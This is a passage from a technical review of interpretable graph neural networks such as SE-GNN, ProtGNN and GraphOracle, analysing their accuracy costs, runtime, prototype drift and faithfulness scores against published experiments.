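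GraphOracle aims to explain classes rather than individual predictions. It ranks the subgraphs for each class by the weights in its last layer, and an additional loss encourages each subgraph to clearly indicate one class. The ranking would follow directly from the calculation if there were only one layer, but Liu and colleagues generally use two. The last layer's weights therefore apply to the outputs of the first, and each output can mix all 100 similarities. If output 1 carried subgraph 2's similarity and output 2 carried subgraph 1's, the ranking would give each subgraph the other's weight.

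Their masking test gives some support to the ranking in practice. On MUTAG, masking the top quarter of the subgraphs lowered the probability of the correct class by 32.4 percentage points, while keeping only that quarter lowered it by 0.2. On average, the top quarter was therefore necessary and nearly sufficient. But it could still contain about 25 subgraphs, more than most readers would examine.

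In the same test, masking half of ProtGNN's prototypes lowered the probability by 3.9 points, and keeping only that half lowered it by 3.4. Liu and colleagues conclude that ProtGNN doesn't explain its classes faithfully. But ProtGNN's last layer receives only similarities to prototypes, so its predictions must depend on them. More likely, the prototypes duplicate each other, so either half gives nearly the same probability as the whole set.

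## What the interpretable module costs in accuracy and time

A network that classifies by comparison with stored cases is restricted in how it can use its embeddings, so it might be less accurate than one with an ordinary final layer. To measure any loss of accuracy fairly, a researcher would train two models with the same encoder and data split, changing only the final module, but published comparisons usually change other things too.

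The measurement also needs enough runs and test examples to separate a real difference from chance. Networks start from random weights, so two runs of the same model rarely give the same accuracy. Accuracy also depends on which examples are in the test set. The standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 1.3 percentage points for an accuracy of 80% on 1,000 test nodes, and almost seven points for an accuracy of 90% on 20 test graphs. Retraining on the same split averages out the effect of the random weights, but not the effect of an unusually easy or hard test set. Testing both models on the same examples helps, because a hard test set then lowers both scores.

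### Changing only the final step

Dai and Wang compared SE-GNN with simpler models that come close to this ideal, because they replace the final layer of a trained GCN or GIN with a vote among the nearest labelled nodes. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Dataset | GCN | GCN with vote | GIN | GIN with vote | SE-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80.8 ± 1.1 | 78.8 ± 1.2 | 80.5 ± 0.8 | 78.8 ± 0.3 | 80.4 ± 0.3 |
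| Citeseer | 71.9 ± 1.0 | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 72.5 ± 0.8 | 69.2 ± 1.2 | 73.8 ± 0.6 |
| Pubmed | 78.4 ± 0.4 | 77.4 ± 0.2 | 78.9 ± 0.2 | 78.8 ± 0.3 | 80.0 ± 0.2 |

The vote lowered accuracy in all six comparisons, by 1.4 points on average. The losses for the GCN on Citeseer and the GIN on Pubmed are small enough to be due to chance, but the other four are more than twice their standard errors.

A loss of this size is unsurprising, because a softmax layer learns a weight for every coordinate of the embedding and can ignore those that don't help to separate the classes, while a similarity score uses them all. The encoder was also trained for the softmax layer, so these figures measure the accuracy lost by adding a vote after training. A GCN trained for the vote from the start might lose less. In the experiments described earlier, Papernot and McDaniel's image classifier stayed within 0.3 points of the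 original network, while the vote in GraphNNK did better or worse than softmax depending on which training snapshot it used.

SE-GNN's accuracy is 0.4 points below the GCN's on Cora, but 1.9 points above it on Citeseer and 1.6 points above it on Pubmed. SE-GNN also has a different encoder and uses contrastive training, so these gains don't show that voting is better than softmax. Dai and Wang credit the gains to the unlabelled nodes that contrastive training brings in.

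Another baseline, SuperGAT, supports this. It is a graph attention network that learns to predict edges as an additional task and keeps an ordinary classifier. It reached 82.4% on Cora, 73.6% on Citeseer and 79.2% on Pubmed, so a network can get similar benefits from extra training without a nearest-neighbour vote. There is no comparison with SE-GNN's own encoder trained with the same contrastive losses but using a softmax layer instead of the vote.

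Using fewer neighbours would make the explanation readable, but the effect on accuracy is also unknown. Dai and Wang always used at least 25 and don't report the accuracy of a vote among three or four, which is about as many as a reader would examine.

### ProtGNN and the networks it is built on

Zhang and colleagues trained a GCN, a GIN and a GAT on five datasets, each with an ordinary classifier and as the encoder of ProtGNN. This is closer to a fair test than SE-GNN's results, since the encoder type stays the same and the additional losses are part of the prototype module. ProtGNN had higher average accuracy in 12 of the 15 comparisons, and its mean advantage across all 15 was 1.7 points. Taken at face value, these results show that the prototypes improved accuracy.

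The individual results vary too much for that conclusion. Graph-Twitter and Graph-SST2 in this table are the sets of sentences converted to graphs, labelled by the sentiment they express:

| Dataset | Encoder | Test graphs (approx.) | Ordinary classifier (%) | ProtGNN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | GIN | 20 | 93.3 ± 2.9 | 90.7 ± 3.2 |
| Graph-Twitter | GIN | 700 | 66.2 ± 1.3 | 75.2 ± 2.8 |
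| Graph-Twitter | GAT | 700 | 69.6 ± 6.5 | 64.8 ± 4.0 |
| Graph-SST2 | GIN | 7,000 | 92.2 ± 0.3 | 92.0 ± 0.2 |

On Graph-Twitter, the same module raised the GIN's accuracy by 9.0 points and lowered the GAT's by 4.8. The loss is about the size of its standard error. The gain is much larger than its standard error, although three runs give only a rough estimate of that error. The module may help the GIN specifically, or the ordinary GIN may have trained badly. With 700 test graphs, the standard deviation between runs should be only about two points, so the GAT's 6.5 suggests that training on this dataset was unstable.

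MUTAG has the opposite problem, because its test set has only 20 graphs. One graph is worth five points in a single run, and the three-run averages of 93.3% for the ordinary GIN and 90.7% for ProtGNN differ by less than that. The ProtGNN figure may also not be a test score. An average over three runs on 20 graphs must be a whole number of graphs out of 60. The other eight MUTAG averages in the table of Zhang and colleagues fit this, but 90.7% equals 49 out of 54, which three runs on 18 graphs would give. Splitting 188 graphs in the ratio 80:10:10 and rounding down leaves 18 graphs for validation and 20 for testing, so 90.7% may be a validation score, or it may be a misprint. If it is correct, ProtGNN made five mistakes in 54 predictions and GIN made four in 60.

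The prototypes had little effect on accuracy on Graph-SST2, which is the most informative dataset because it is the largest and so has the least sampling noise. ProtGNN's average accuracy was 0.2 points higher than the ordinary network's with a GCN, 0.2 lower with a GIN and 1.0 higher with a GAT.

Two choices may have favoured ProtGNN elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues report that their weights for the cluster and separation costs gave the best performance on BBBP, where ProtGNN's gain with a GCN was 4.8 points, but they don't describe a similar search for the ordinary networks. They also found that accuracy on BBBP and Graph-Twitter rose steeply with the number of prototypes and levelled off after five per class. Using only one or two per class to make the model easier to understand would therefore reduce accuracy.

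Pruning the input, as ProtGNN+ does, also lowered accuracy slightly with a GCN, by 0.9 to 3.4 points across all five datasets. With the other two encoders, accuracy rose about as often as it fell.

### When other teams train the same models

Designers usually know how to get good results from their own model, so tests by other teams are a useful check. For *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) trained ProtGNN and both versions of PIGNN, the model that compares prototypes with single nodes. In their naming, PIGNN+P is based on ProtoPNet and PIGNN+T on TesNet. They also trained GISST, which has no prototypes and learns which edges and features to keep. The table shows average accuracy over five runs, in per cent.

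| Dataset | ProtGNN | PIGNN+P | PIGNN+T | GISST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | 85 | 86 | 86 | 87 |
| MUTAG | 82 | 82 | 84 | 86 |
| Ba2Motif | 51 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| BAMultiShapes | 64 | 96 | 92 | 79 |

On the two sets of molecules, the models' accuracies are within four percentage points of each other, a difference of less than one test graph on MUTAG. On the synthetic datasets, ProtGNN did far worse than PIGNN. Its 51% accuracy on Ba2Motif is what guessing would give, and Christiansen and colleagues note that it tended to predict the more common class. They include no ordinary GNN, so their table compares the interpretable models only with each other and doesn't show how much accuracy any of them loses by being interpretable.

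ProtGNN's architecture may explain the failure. Only five of the roughly 30 nodes in a Ba2Motif graph belong to the motif. ProtGNN pools all the nodes before comparing the graph with its prototypes, so the other 25 or so could obscure the motif. PIGNN keeps the best match among individual nodes, which suits a small motif in a large random graph.

Later results make this explanation unlikely. In Liu and colleagues' tests of GraphOracle, ProtGNN reached 99.6% accuracy on Ba2Motif, so pooling the whole graph doesn't prevent it from learning the task.

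The encoder may explain part of the difference. In the same experiments, an ordinary GIN reached 99.8%, while a GCN, a GAT and GraphSAGE (another common GNN) all reached only about 52%. In the usual version of Ba2Motif, all nodes have identical features. If every node starts with the value 1, averaging the neighbours' values always gives 1, so the network learns nothing about the graph's shape. Adding the values, as a GIN does, gives the number of neighbours. Liu and colleagues don't say which encoder they gave ProtGNN, but its accuracy suggests a GIN. Christiansen and colleagues describe ProtGNN as using a GCN or a GAT.

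But the encoder can't be the whole explanation. Christiansen and colleagues gave each node its number of edges and triangles as features, and a house contains a triangle while a five-node cycle doesn't. Their PIGNN models also used a GCN, and they classified nearly every graph correctly. The other possible causes are the training settings and the code. Christiansen and colleagues moved the original implementations into a shared framework, and could have introduced an error or an unsuitable default without noticing. The 51% therefore looks more like the result of a failed training run than a loss of accuracy from using prototypes. ProtGNN's 64% on BAMultiShapes could have the same cause, but Liu and colleagues didn't use that dataset, so their results can't be used to check.

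Unlike the 2023 comparison, theirs includes ordinary networks. They used one data split per dataset and trained each model five times. Mutagenicity is the larger of the two datasets called MUTAG. BACE contains molecules labelled by whether they block an enzyme, and HIN contains the hospital contact graphs. BA-LRP consists of random graphs grown by one of two rules, which make new nodes more likely to join either well-connected or poorly connected nodes. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

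| Dataset | Ordinary GIN | ProtGNN | PGIB | GraphOracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 88.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 91.0 |
| Mutagenicity | 81.9 | 80.4 | 75.0 | 76.1 |
| BACE | 83.4 | 79.6 | 65.4 | 83.4 |
| Ba2Motif | 99.8 | 99.6 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| BA-LRP | 100.0 | 99.8 | 80.3 | 100.0 |
| HIN | 86.3 | 86.1 | 86.4 | 88.2 |

ProtGNN was less accurate than the GIN on all six datasets, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found a small average gain. Its accuracy was 10 points lower on MUTAG, a difference of only two of the 20 test graphs. It was about four points lower on BACE, under two on Mutagenicity and at most 0.2 on the other three. Results on a set as small as MUTAG can also be misleading, because ProtGNN averaged 98.9% on the MUTAG validation graphs and 78.0% on the test graphs, a much bigger gap than the one between ProtGNN and the GIN.

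PGIB matched the GIN on HIN but scored 7 to 46 points lower on the other datasets. On Ba2Motif it classified only 50.7% of its training graphs correctly, so it never learned the task. An ordinary GIN fitted those graphs perfectly, and PGIB is itself built on a GIN. PGIB also did worse than ProtGNN on MUTAG, whereas Seo and colleagues had found that it did better.

Differences in tuning probably explain some of this. Liu and colleagues searched over learning rates, layer sizes, the number of subgraphs and other settings for GraphOracle, but over only a few settings for the GIN. They ran ProtGNN and PGIB mostly with the published settings, so their table may exaggerate how much accuracy those two models lose. GraphOracle's average over the six datasets is within 0.2 points of the GIN's, but the extra tuning favours GraphOracle in that comparison too. On Mutagenicity, GraphOracle scores almost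 six points below the GIN, and because this is the largest of the molecular datasets, a loss there is the least likely to be due to chance.

Magister and colleagues compared GIP, the prototype model that first simplifies the graph into clusters, with their own Subgraph Concept Network and two simpler networks that also predict from recurring patterns. GIP reached at least 99% accuracy on all four synthetic datasets, including Grid-House, where the other three models scored between 50% and 90%.

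GIP had the lowest average accuracy on both real datasets. On Mutagenicity it scored 78.4%, while the other three models scored between 78.8% and 80.5%. On Reddit-Binary, which represents online discussions as graphs of users and their replies, it scored 88.9%, while the others scored between 89.9% and 91.2%. GIP's uncertainty range on Reddit-Binary is 85.1% to 92.7%, so its last place there could easily be chance. Synthetic graphs suit prototypes because every example of a class contains the same planted motif, so results on them may understate the loss of accuracy on real graphs. All four models are interpretable, so these results, like the 2023 comparison, don't show how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model instead of an ordinary one.

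### Time to train

Zhang and colleagues timed training on BBBP with a single graphics processor. The GCN took 177.9 seconds. ProtGNN, which adds prototypes, took 506.3 seconds, about 2.8 times as long, and ProtGNN+, which also highlights subgraphs, took 632.7 seconds, about 3.6 times as long as the GCN. Using tree search throughout took over two hours, at least 40 times as long as the GCN.

The additional 328 seconds reported for ProtGNN seems too short for the procedure in the paper. With about 1,630 training graphs in BBBP, each projection needs more than 8,000 searches, and a full training run of 500 epochs includes eight projections. If the 328 seconds covered them all, each search took about five milliseconds. But for a 24-atom molecule, even the first of a search's 20 attempts can require encoding up to 190 subgraphs (19 removals with up to ten candidates each), which seems unlikely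 to fit in five milliseconds. The timed version may have searched only some of the training graphs, or training may have stopped early. In either case, a full projection would take longer than the published time suggests.

If early stopping ends a ProtGNN run before the first projection, training takes less time, but the prototypes correspond to no real subgraph. Liu and colleagues moved the first projection from epoch 150 to epoch 50 so that it happened at least once on every dataset.

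Models that avoid the search can train faster. On Ba2Motif, GraphOracle finished almost 13 times as fast as the next fastest method, a post-hoc explainer whose time included training the network it explained.

Training time is also a one-off cost, which makes it easier to accept than a new search for every explanation, as GNNExplainer requires.

### Time to predict

ProtGNN adds almost no time to a prediction. After encoding the graph, a two-class model only computes the distances to its ten prototypes and a weighted sum. ProtGNN+ is slower because it also encodes a separate subgraph for each prototype, so it runs the encoder about eleven times instead of once.

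SE-GNN has the opposite pattern, with its main cost at prediction. It compares every edge near the target with every edge near every labelled node, so Dai and Wang give the cost of one prediction as roughly

$$d\cdot|E_t|\cdot\sum_{l}|E_l|$$

where *d* is the number of coordinates in an embedding, $|E_t|$ is the number of edges within two steps of the target, and the sum adds up the edges within two steps of each labelled node. Suppose there are 140 labelled nodes and each neighbourhood, including the target's, has 30 edges. SE-GNN then compares 126,000 pairs of edges. With 64 coordinates, that takes about eight million multiplications, while a softmax layer for seven classes needs 448.

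A modern computer can do eight million multiplications almost instantly, so the extra time hardly matters on a small citation graph. But it grows quickly in denser graphs. If every neighbourhood had 300 edges instead of 30, there would be 100 times as many pairs to compare. In a social network, where two steps can reach thousands of people, a single prediction could require billions of comparisons. SE-GNN also gets slower as the number of labelled nodes grows, whereas the time for a softmax prediction doesn't depend on that number.

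SE-GNN uses sampling to avoid the full comparison during training. Dai and Wang's figure for the training computation counts only the positives and negatives in the loss, but SE-GNN must also score the other nodes of the same class before it can choose the K most similar, so the actual computation is somewhat higher.

A similar shortcut could speed up prediction. SE-GNN could rank the labelled nodes by node similarity, which takes little compute, and match edges only for the best candidates. It would then miss any labelled node whose surroundings closely resemble the target's but whose own embedding does not. If the two similarities have equal weights, such a node could belong among the nearest neighbours.

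## Checking that the case shown is the case the model compared

These explanations show labels, scores and drawings, while the model computes with vectors. Part of an explanation is exact if the reader could use it to recompute what the model did, and approximate if it could look the same when the model had done something else. The table shows which parts are exact and which are approximate for SE-GNN, ProtGNN and ProtGNN+, the version of ProtGNN that scores a weighted part of the input against each prototype.

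| Model | What the reader sees | What the model uses | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE-GNN | labels and weights of some neighbours | labels and weights of all K neighbours | exact only if the list is complete |
| SE-GNN | drawings of two neighbourhoods | similarities between learned embeddings | approximate |
| ProtGNN | similarity scores and last-layer weights | the same numbers | exact |
| ProtGNN | a subgraph for each prototype | a stored vector | exact at projection, approximate afterwards |
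| ProtGNN | a highlighted part of the input | the embedding of the whole input | approximate |
| ProtGNN+ | the edges with the highest weights | every edge, multiplied by its weight | approximate |

The approximate entries follow from the models' equations. Invented numbers can illustrate what those equations allow, but measuring the size of each gap requires a trained model.

### Three neighbours out of 25

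At least 25 neighbours vote on each SE-GNN prediction, but a display would probably show about three. If there are 25 neighbours and their overall similarities fall in equal steps from 0.95 to 0.71, the three nearest account for 13% of the vote at a temperature of 1. The display would have to show 23 neighbours to cover 90% of the vote. With 50 neighbours and steps of the same size, the top three account for under 8%.

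The displayed neighbours may not belong to the class the model predicts. In the same example, if the 11 nearest papers are about neural networks and the other 14 are about theory, the model predicts theory with a probability of 53%.

If SE-GNN uses cosine similarity, a list of the top three neighbours is never sufficient, because they would hold only about half the vote even if they scored 1 and the other 22 scored −1. A distance-based similarity could give the top three a much larger share. The simplest remedy is to print each class's total weight beside the few neighbours shown, which for Cora means seven numbers.

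Even a complete list would not explain the similarities. Dai and Wang showed their annotators drawings that place nodes by their features, but SE-GNN compares learned embeddings, which might depend heavily on a few words and not at all on hundreds of others. Two papers could therefore be far apart in the drawing but close together in the embeddings, or the reverse. The annotators rated the neighbourhoods as similar, but the resemblance they noticed may have had little to do with the model's score.

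### Drawings that go out of date

ProtGNN's training keeps changing both the stored prototypes and the encoder after each projection. Suppose a prototype and the subgraph drawn for it are both at (1, 0) just after projection, so they have the highest possible similarity, 9.21. Some epochs later, the prototype has moved to (1.2, 0.1), and the encoder places the subgraph at (0.9, −0.1). The squared distance is now 0.13 and the similarity is 2.16. A different training subgraph might be closer to the prototype by then, but the drawing still shows the old one.

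Early stopping can leave the final model with prototypes that have drifted since their last projection. Zhang and colleagues project every 50 epochs, so if a run stops at epoch 249, its prototypes have been drifting for 49 epochs, since the projection at epoch 200. If runs are equally likely to stop at any point between projections, the prototypes drift for about 25 epochs on average.

The choice of which weights to keep could make this worse. Many training programs keep the weights from the epoch with the highest validation accuracy. Projection moves each prototype away from its trained position, which will often lower accuracy until further training compensates. The best epoch would then tend to come well after a projection, when the prototypes and their drawings have had time to drift apart. This is an inference from the procedure, and the drift may be small late in training, when the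 weights change slowly.

ProtoPNet avoids the problem by training in a different order. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) describes how training first adjusts the encoder and the prototypes, then projects the prototypes, and finally adjusts only the last layer. Nothing that affects the distances changes after projection, so every picture still matches its vector. ProtGNN could end its training the same way.

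### Parts of the input that the drawing leaves out

ProtGNN compares each prototype with the whole input graph, so an exact display would show the complete molecule next to each prototype. ProtGNN+ compares each prototype with a part of the input, but bonds too weak to appear in the drawing still affect the comparison. Suppose a molecule has 28 bonds, six with a weight of 0.9 and 22 with a weight of 0.2, which keeps the total just within the size budget. A drawing of the six strongest bonds would leave out 45% of the total weight.

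The effect on the score could be smaller or larger than 45%. If the encoder multiplies each message by the weight of its edge, a message that crosses two weak bonds shrinks to 4% of its strength. But there are 22 weak bonds, and their messages add up.

Information can also leak in through the atoms, because reducing a bond's weight doesn't remove the atoms at its ends. An atom whose bonds all have zero weight still contributes its own features to the pooled embedding unless the code deletes it. Information can leak in through the edge weights too, because ProtGNN+ computes them from node embeddings that already contain information from the surrounding graph. Changing an atom outside the drawing could therefore change which bonds the drawing highlights.

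For image models, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, turned this kind of leakage into something measurable. They define misalignment as the largest change in a prototype's similarity that any alteration outside the highlighted region can produce:

$$\Delta=\max_{\bar x}\ \lVert \mathrm{sim}(p,f(x))-\mathrm{sim}(p,f(\bar x))\rVert$$

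Here $\bar x$ is any version of the image *x* that differs only outside the region. If the region contains everything that affects the similarity, Δ is zero.

Their test takes the prototype with the highest score for a bird photograph and draws a box around the most active tenth of its heat map. It then uses gradient descent to change the pixels outside the box so as to lower the score as far as possible. In one example, the score fell by 75% although nothing inside the box had changed. The test also records how far the box moves and how many prototypes of other classes overtake the original one.

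The definition also applies to graphs. In the earlier citation example, paper A ends with the embedding (2.25, 2.0). Suppose a prototype is at the same point. Removing the counted words from paper D moves A's embedding to (2.25, 1.5) and lowers its similarity to the prototype from 9.21 to 1.61, a fall of 83%, but a drawing of A, B and C stays the same.

As a remedy, Sacha and colleagues also propose passing each image through the network twice during training, the second time with everything outside the highlighted region blacked out, and penalising any difference between the two similarity maps. A graph model could be trained the same way, using the full input graph and the drawn subgraph, though a lower average difference would not guarantee that any particular drawing was complete.

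### Faithful to the prototypes but not to the graph

Christiansen and colleagues suggest a general reason for these gaps. The last layer of a prototype model uses only the prototype scores, so an explanation in terms of prototypes is faithful by construction. But showing this explanation to a person requires translating it into nodes, edges and features. Christiansen and colleagues call that translation "usually inexact" because embeddings and subgraphs do not correspond one to one, and they conclude that the translated explanation is no longer guaranteed to be faithful.

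An explanation can therefore be faithful to the prototypes but not to the input. For example, a molecule may have scored 2.40 against M1, but not because of the nitro group given as the reason.

The correspondence can fail for molecules with different ring structures, such as decalin and bicyclopentyl. Decalin has two six-carbon rings that share a bond, while bicyclopentyl has two five-carbon rings joined by a bond. Both contain ten carbons and 18 hydrogens. In each, two adjacent carbons have three carbon neighbours and the other eight have two. Every atom in one molecule has a counterpart in the other with matching neighbours, and those neighbours have matching neighbours in turn, however many steps one follows. If the only features are the chemical elements, message passing therefore gives each atom and its counterpart the same vector in every round.

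The two molecules therefore have identical embeddings, and ProtGNN would give one the maximum similarity to a prototype made from the other, even though a chemist would see two different ring systems. Features that record ring sizes would separate them, so the problem depends on what information the dataset supplies.

This supports the premise of Christiansen and colleagues but doesn't prove their diagnosis. They offer it as a possible reason why the subgraphs in their experiments were often unfaithful, and they didn't test it separately. A lack of one-to-one correspondence does little harm if all the subgraphs near a prototype look alike. It also can't explain the poor results of GISST, which has no prototypes. Christiansen and colleagues leave the causes in other kinds of model to later work.

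### What similarity means to an image model

Image researchers have tested whether patches with similar embeddings also look similar to people. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that a ProtoPNet explanation makes sense only if two patches have similar embeddings exactly when they look similar to a person. They found patches that had similar embeddings but looked different, and patches that looked similar but had different embeddings.

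The "Head on Stomach" experiment started with a correctly classified photograph in which, for example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head. The researchers then searched for a change to the relevant pixels, too small for a person to see, that would move the match somewhere else. In the example that gave the experiment its name, the head prototype matched the bird's stomach, with an even higher similarity than it had originally matched the head, and the network still identified the species correctly.

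The attack was tested on 200 correctly classified photographs. It targeted each photograph's five best-matching prototypes and counted as a success if at least one moved. It succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with one network and 93.0% with another. Training the networks to resist such attacks reduced these rates to 34% and 27%, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 20 percentage points.

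In their other experiment, which involved no attack, they compressed all the images of 100 randomly chosen species as low-quality JPEG files, left the other 100 species alone, and trained three networks. Accuracy was 80% to 82% on test images with the same pattern of compression, but only 45% to 50% on the original test images. The two test sets differ only in the images of the 100 compressed species. If those are half of the images, accuracy on them fell by 63 to 72 percentage points.

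The networks had learned to use traces of compression that people barely notice. The explanations showed matching bird parts, with no sign that compression mattered. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed training images at random, regardless of species, accuracy became nearly the same on both test sets, though the prototype scores still varied somewhat.

More recently, Schlinge and colleagues retrained three prototype networks on four sets of images. On the bird photographs, an average of 1,348 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes scored more than a tenth of the highest score for the image, while displays usually show only a few. A reader would have far fewer prototypes to check for one class, because about 99.3% of the weights in the last layer were zero. That leaves about 14 nonzero weights per species, still more than the number of prototypes in a typical display.

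Schlinge and colleagues also found that a prototype's meaning often seemed clear from one photograph but became unclear when they compared that photograph with the prototype's closest training image. Most prototypes responded to several parts of the bird across the test set. The networks' accuracies on the bird and car datasets were 5% to 10% below the published ones, and the researchers acknowledge that their training was not optimal. Better-trained networks might therefore have clearer prototypes.

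One of their three networks, PIPNet, did better on most measures. It is trained to assign the same prototype to two altered views of an image patch, and only about 68 of its prototypes were active per photograph. SE-GNN's contrastive losses have a similar purpose, so they may also make its similarities more stable, at least under the kinds of alteration used in training.

Graph models have the same general problem, because they also measure similarity with a learned encoder. The attack's success rates don't apply to graphs, though, since removing a bond or replacing an atom makes a visible change. Word counts in a citation graph are easier to alter unnoticed, because few drawings show them.

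A closer parallel to the JPEG experiment would arise if one laboratory's data files listed hydrogens as separate atoms, another's omitted them, and most of the mutagenic molecules came from the first. A GNN could then separate the classes by the presence of hydrogens. Chemists usually leave hydrogens out of their drawings, so a prototype and an input could look alike even though the model computed a large difference between them. However, ProtGNN has only ten prototype scores for a two-class problem, so its explanations can show them all, whereas those of an image model with 2,000 prototypes leave most out.

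### Checks that a user can run

Some of these gaps are easy to measure in a trained model. Zhang and colleagues have released ProtGNN's code, so a user can run the following checks on it:

1. **Encode each drawn prototype again.** Run the final encoder on the subgraph by itself and measure the squared distance to the stored vector. Immediately after projection it should be zero, apart from rounding.
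2. **Judge the distance against others.** Compare it with the distances from the prototype to typical input graphs and to other training subgraphs. The similarity score is a poor guide here, because a squared distance of just 0.001 lowers it from 9.21 to 6.81. If another subgraph of the same class is closer, the drawing shows the wrong case.
3. **Replace the vectors and count changed predictions.** Substitute the new embeddings of the drawn subgraphs for the stored prototypes, keep the last layer fixed, and classify a set of graphs both ways.

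The earlier ProtGNN example shows why the third check matters. The molecule had a squared distance of 0.1 to the prototype M1, which supplied most of its score for "mutagenic". Suppose its squared distance to the subgraph drawn for M1 is now 1. The replacement lowers the total for "mutagenic" from 2.62 to 0.92, below the 1.39 for "harmless", so the prediction changes. The original prediction depended on a vector that the drawn subgraph no longer represented.

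This check doesn't need labels, so a user can run it on far more graphs than the test set contains. That is useful for MUTAG, because if none of 20 test graphs show a change, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of changes is still 14%. With no changes in 300 graphs, the limit is 1%.

For ProtGNN+, the user can also delete every edge and atom outside each drawing, encode what remains at full weight, and compare the new similarities with the ones the model used. A large difference means the drawing doesn't account for the score. For SE-GNN, the user can repeat the vote with only the displayed neighbours and count how often the predicted class changes.

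If the prototype check finds drift, the user can fix it by projecting the prototypes again, freezing them and the encoder, and retraining only the last layer. The user should then measure accuracy again, because the published accuracy may have been measured with the prototypes in different positions. Showing the ten training subgraphs closest to each prototype, instead of one, would also reveal cases where the model treats very different structures as the same, as with decalin and bicyclopentyl.

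## Measuring whether the highlighted subgraph drives the prediction

To find out whether the highlighted part of an input produced the prediction, a tester has to change the input, not just compare a prototype with its drawing. If an explanation highlights a molecule's nitro group, for example, the tester can run the model on the nitro group alone and on the molecule without it, and see whether the label changes.

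### Running the model on each part

The test keeps the trained model fixed and changes only the graph:

1. Run the model on the full graph *G* and record the class probabilities.
2. Extract the explanation subgraph $\mathcal E$ and run the model on it alone.
3. Run the model on the remainder $\mathcal C$, which is everything outside $\mathcal E$.
4. Compare both predictions with the original one.
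5. Choose a random subgraph $\mathcal R$ of the same size as $\mathcal E$ and repeat steps 2 to 4 with it.

Step 2 tests whether the explanation is sufficient, and step 3 tests whether it is necessary. Step 5 gives the scores that an uninformative explanation would get.

Christiansen and colleagues use three scores. Unfaithfulness, or Unf, compares the class probabilities for the explanation subgraph with those for the full graph:

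$$\mathrm{Unf}=1-\exp\big(-\mathrm{KL}(p(Y\mid G)\,\|\,p(Y\mid\mathcal E))\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows without limit as they differ more. The exponential converts the divergence to a score between 0 and 1, where lower is better. Suppose a model gives the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) for a full molecule and (0.6, 0.4) for the explanation subgraph. The divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23, and Unf is about 0.20.

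The other two scores, Fid⁻ and Fid⁺, use only the predicted labels:

$$\mathrm{Fid}^-=\big|\mathbb 1\{\hat y=y\}-\mathbb 1\{\hat y^{\mathcal E}=y\}\big|,\qquad \mathrm{Fid}^+=\big|\mathbb 1\{\hat y=y\}-\mathbb 1\{\hat y^{\mathcal C}=y\}\big|$$

Here *y* is the true label, $\hat y$ is the prediction for the full graph, and $\hat y^{\mathcal E}$ and $\hat y^{\mathcal C}$ are the predictions for the two parts. The symbol $\mathbb 1$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. With two classes, the average over many graphs is the share of graphs whose predicted label changes. A low Fid⁻ means the explanation is sufficient, and a high Fid⁺ means it is necessary.

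Unf and Fid⁻ both measure sufficiency, but they can disagree. In the example above, the label stays the same, so Fid⁻ is 0 although Unf is 0.20. If the probabilities instead went from (0.52, 0.48) to (0.48, 0.52), Fid⁻ would be 1 and Unf would be only 0.003.

The best realistic value of Fid⁺ is often well below 1. Suppose half the graphs in a dataset contain a house, the other half contain a cycle, and the model classifies them all correctly. If each explanation covers the whole motif, removing it leaves a random graph with no information about the class. Whatever the model predicts for these remainders, it will match the original prediction about half the time. A perfect explanation would therefore get a Fid⁺ of about 0.5, and a higher score would require remainders that push the model towards the wrong class. For the same reason, an explanation with no useful information would get a Fid⁻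 of about 0.5.

### Scores for ProtGNN, PIGNN and GISST

Christiansen and colleagues applied these scores to the four models whose accuracy they had compared: ProtGNN, the two versions of PIGNN, and GISST, which has no prototypes. GISST gives every edge an importance score and shows the highest-scoring edges that connect a preset number of nodes. The researchers isolated each explanation by deleting the nodes and edges outside it, rather than only setting features to zero, as in an earlier definition of unfaithfulness.

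They trained each model five times on each of four datasets, holding out 10% of the graphs for testing. They left ProtGNN out of the faithfulness scores for the two synthetic datasets, where it mostly predicted the more common class. A model that gave every graph the same label would have a perfect Fid⁻ of 0 whichever subgraph it highlighted.

In the table, the first number in each pair is the average score for the model's own explanation subgraphs, and the second is the average for random subgraphs of the same size.

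| Dataset | Model | Unf (lower is better) | Fid⁻ (lower is better) | Fid⁺ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | GISST | 0.22 / 0.15 | 0.29 / 0.21 | 0.16 / 0.20 |
| BBBP | PIGNN+P | 0.07 / 0.16 | 0.07 / 0.20 | 0.33 / 0.22 |
| BBBP | PIGNN+T | 0.10 / 0.15 | 0.14 / 0.22 | 0.30 / 0.27 |
| BBBP | ProtGNN | 0.15 / 0.27 | 0.14 / 0.23 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| MUTAG | GISST | 0.11 / 0.13 | 0.31 / 0.41 | 0.50 / 0.38 |
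| MUTAG | PIGNN+P | 0.12 / 0.18 | 0.26 / 0.59 | 0.42 / 0.52 |
| MUTAG | PIGNN+T | 0.14 / 0.08 | 0.40 / 0.51 | 0.37 / 0.40 |
| MUTAG | ProtGNN | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.10 / 0.18 | 0.34 / 0.20 |
| Ba2Motif | GISST | 0.13 / 0.32 | 0.14 / 0.32 | 0.51 / 0.52 |
| Ba2Motif | PIGNN+P | 0.50 / 0.42 | 0.59 / 0.50 | 0.01 / 0.50 |
| Ba2Motif | PIGNN+T | 0.03 / 0.08 | 0.21 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.56 |
| BAMultiShapes | GISST | 0.11 / 0.13 | 0.20 / 0.27 | 0.42 / 0.39 |
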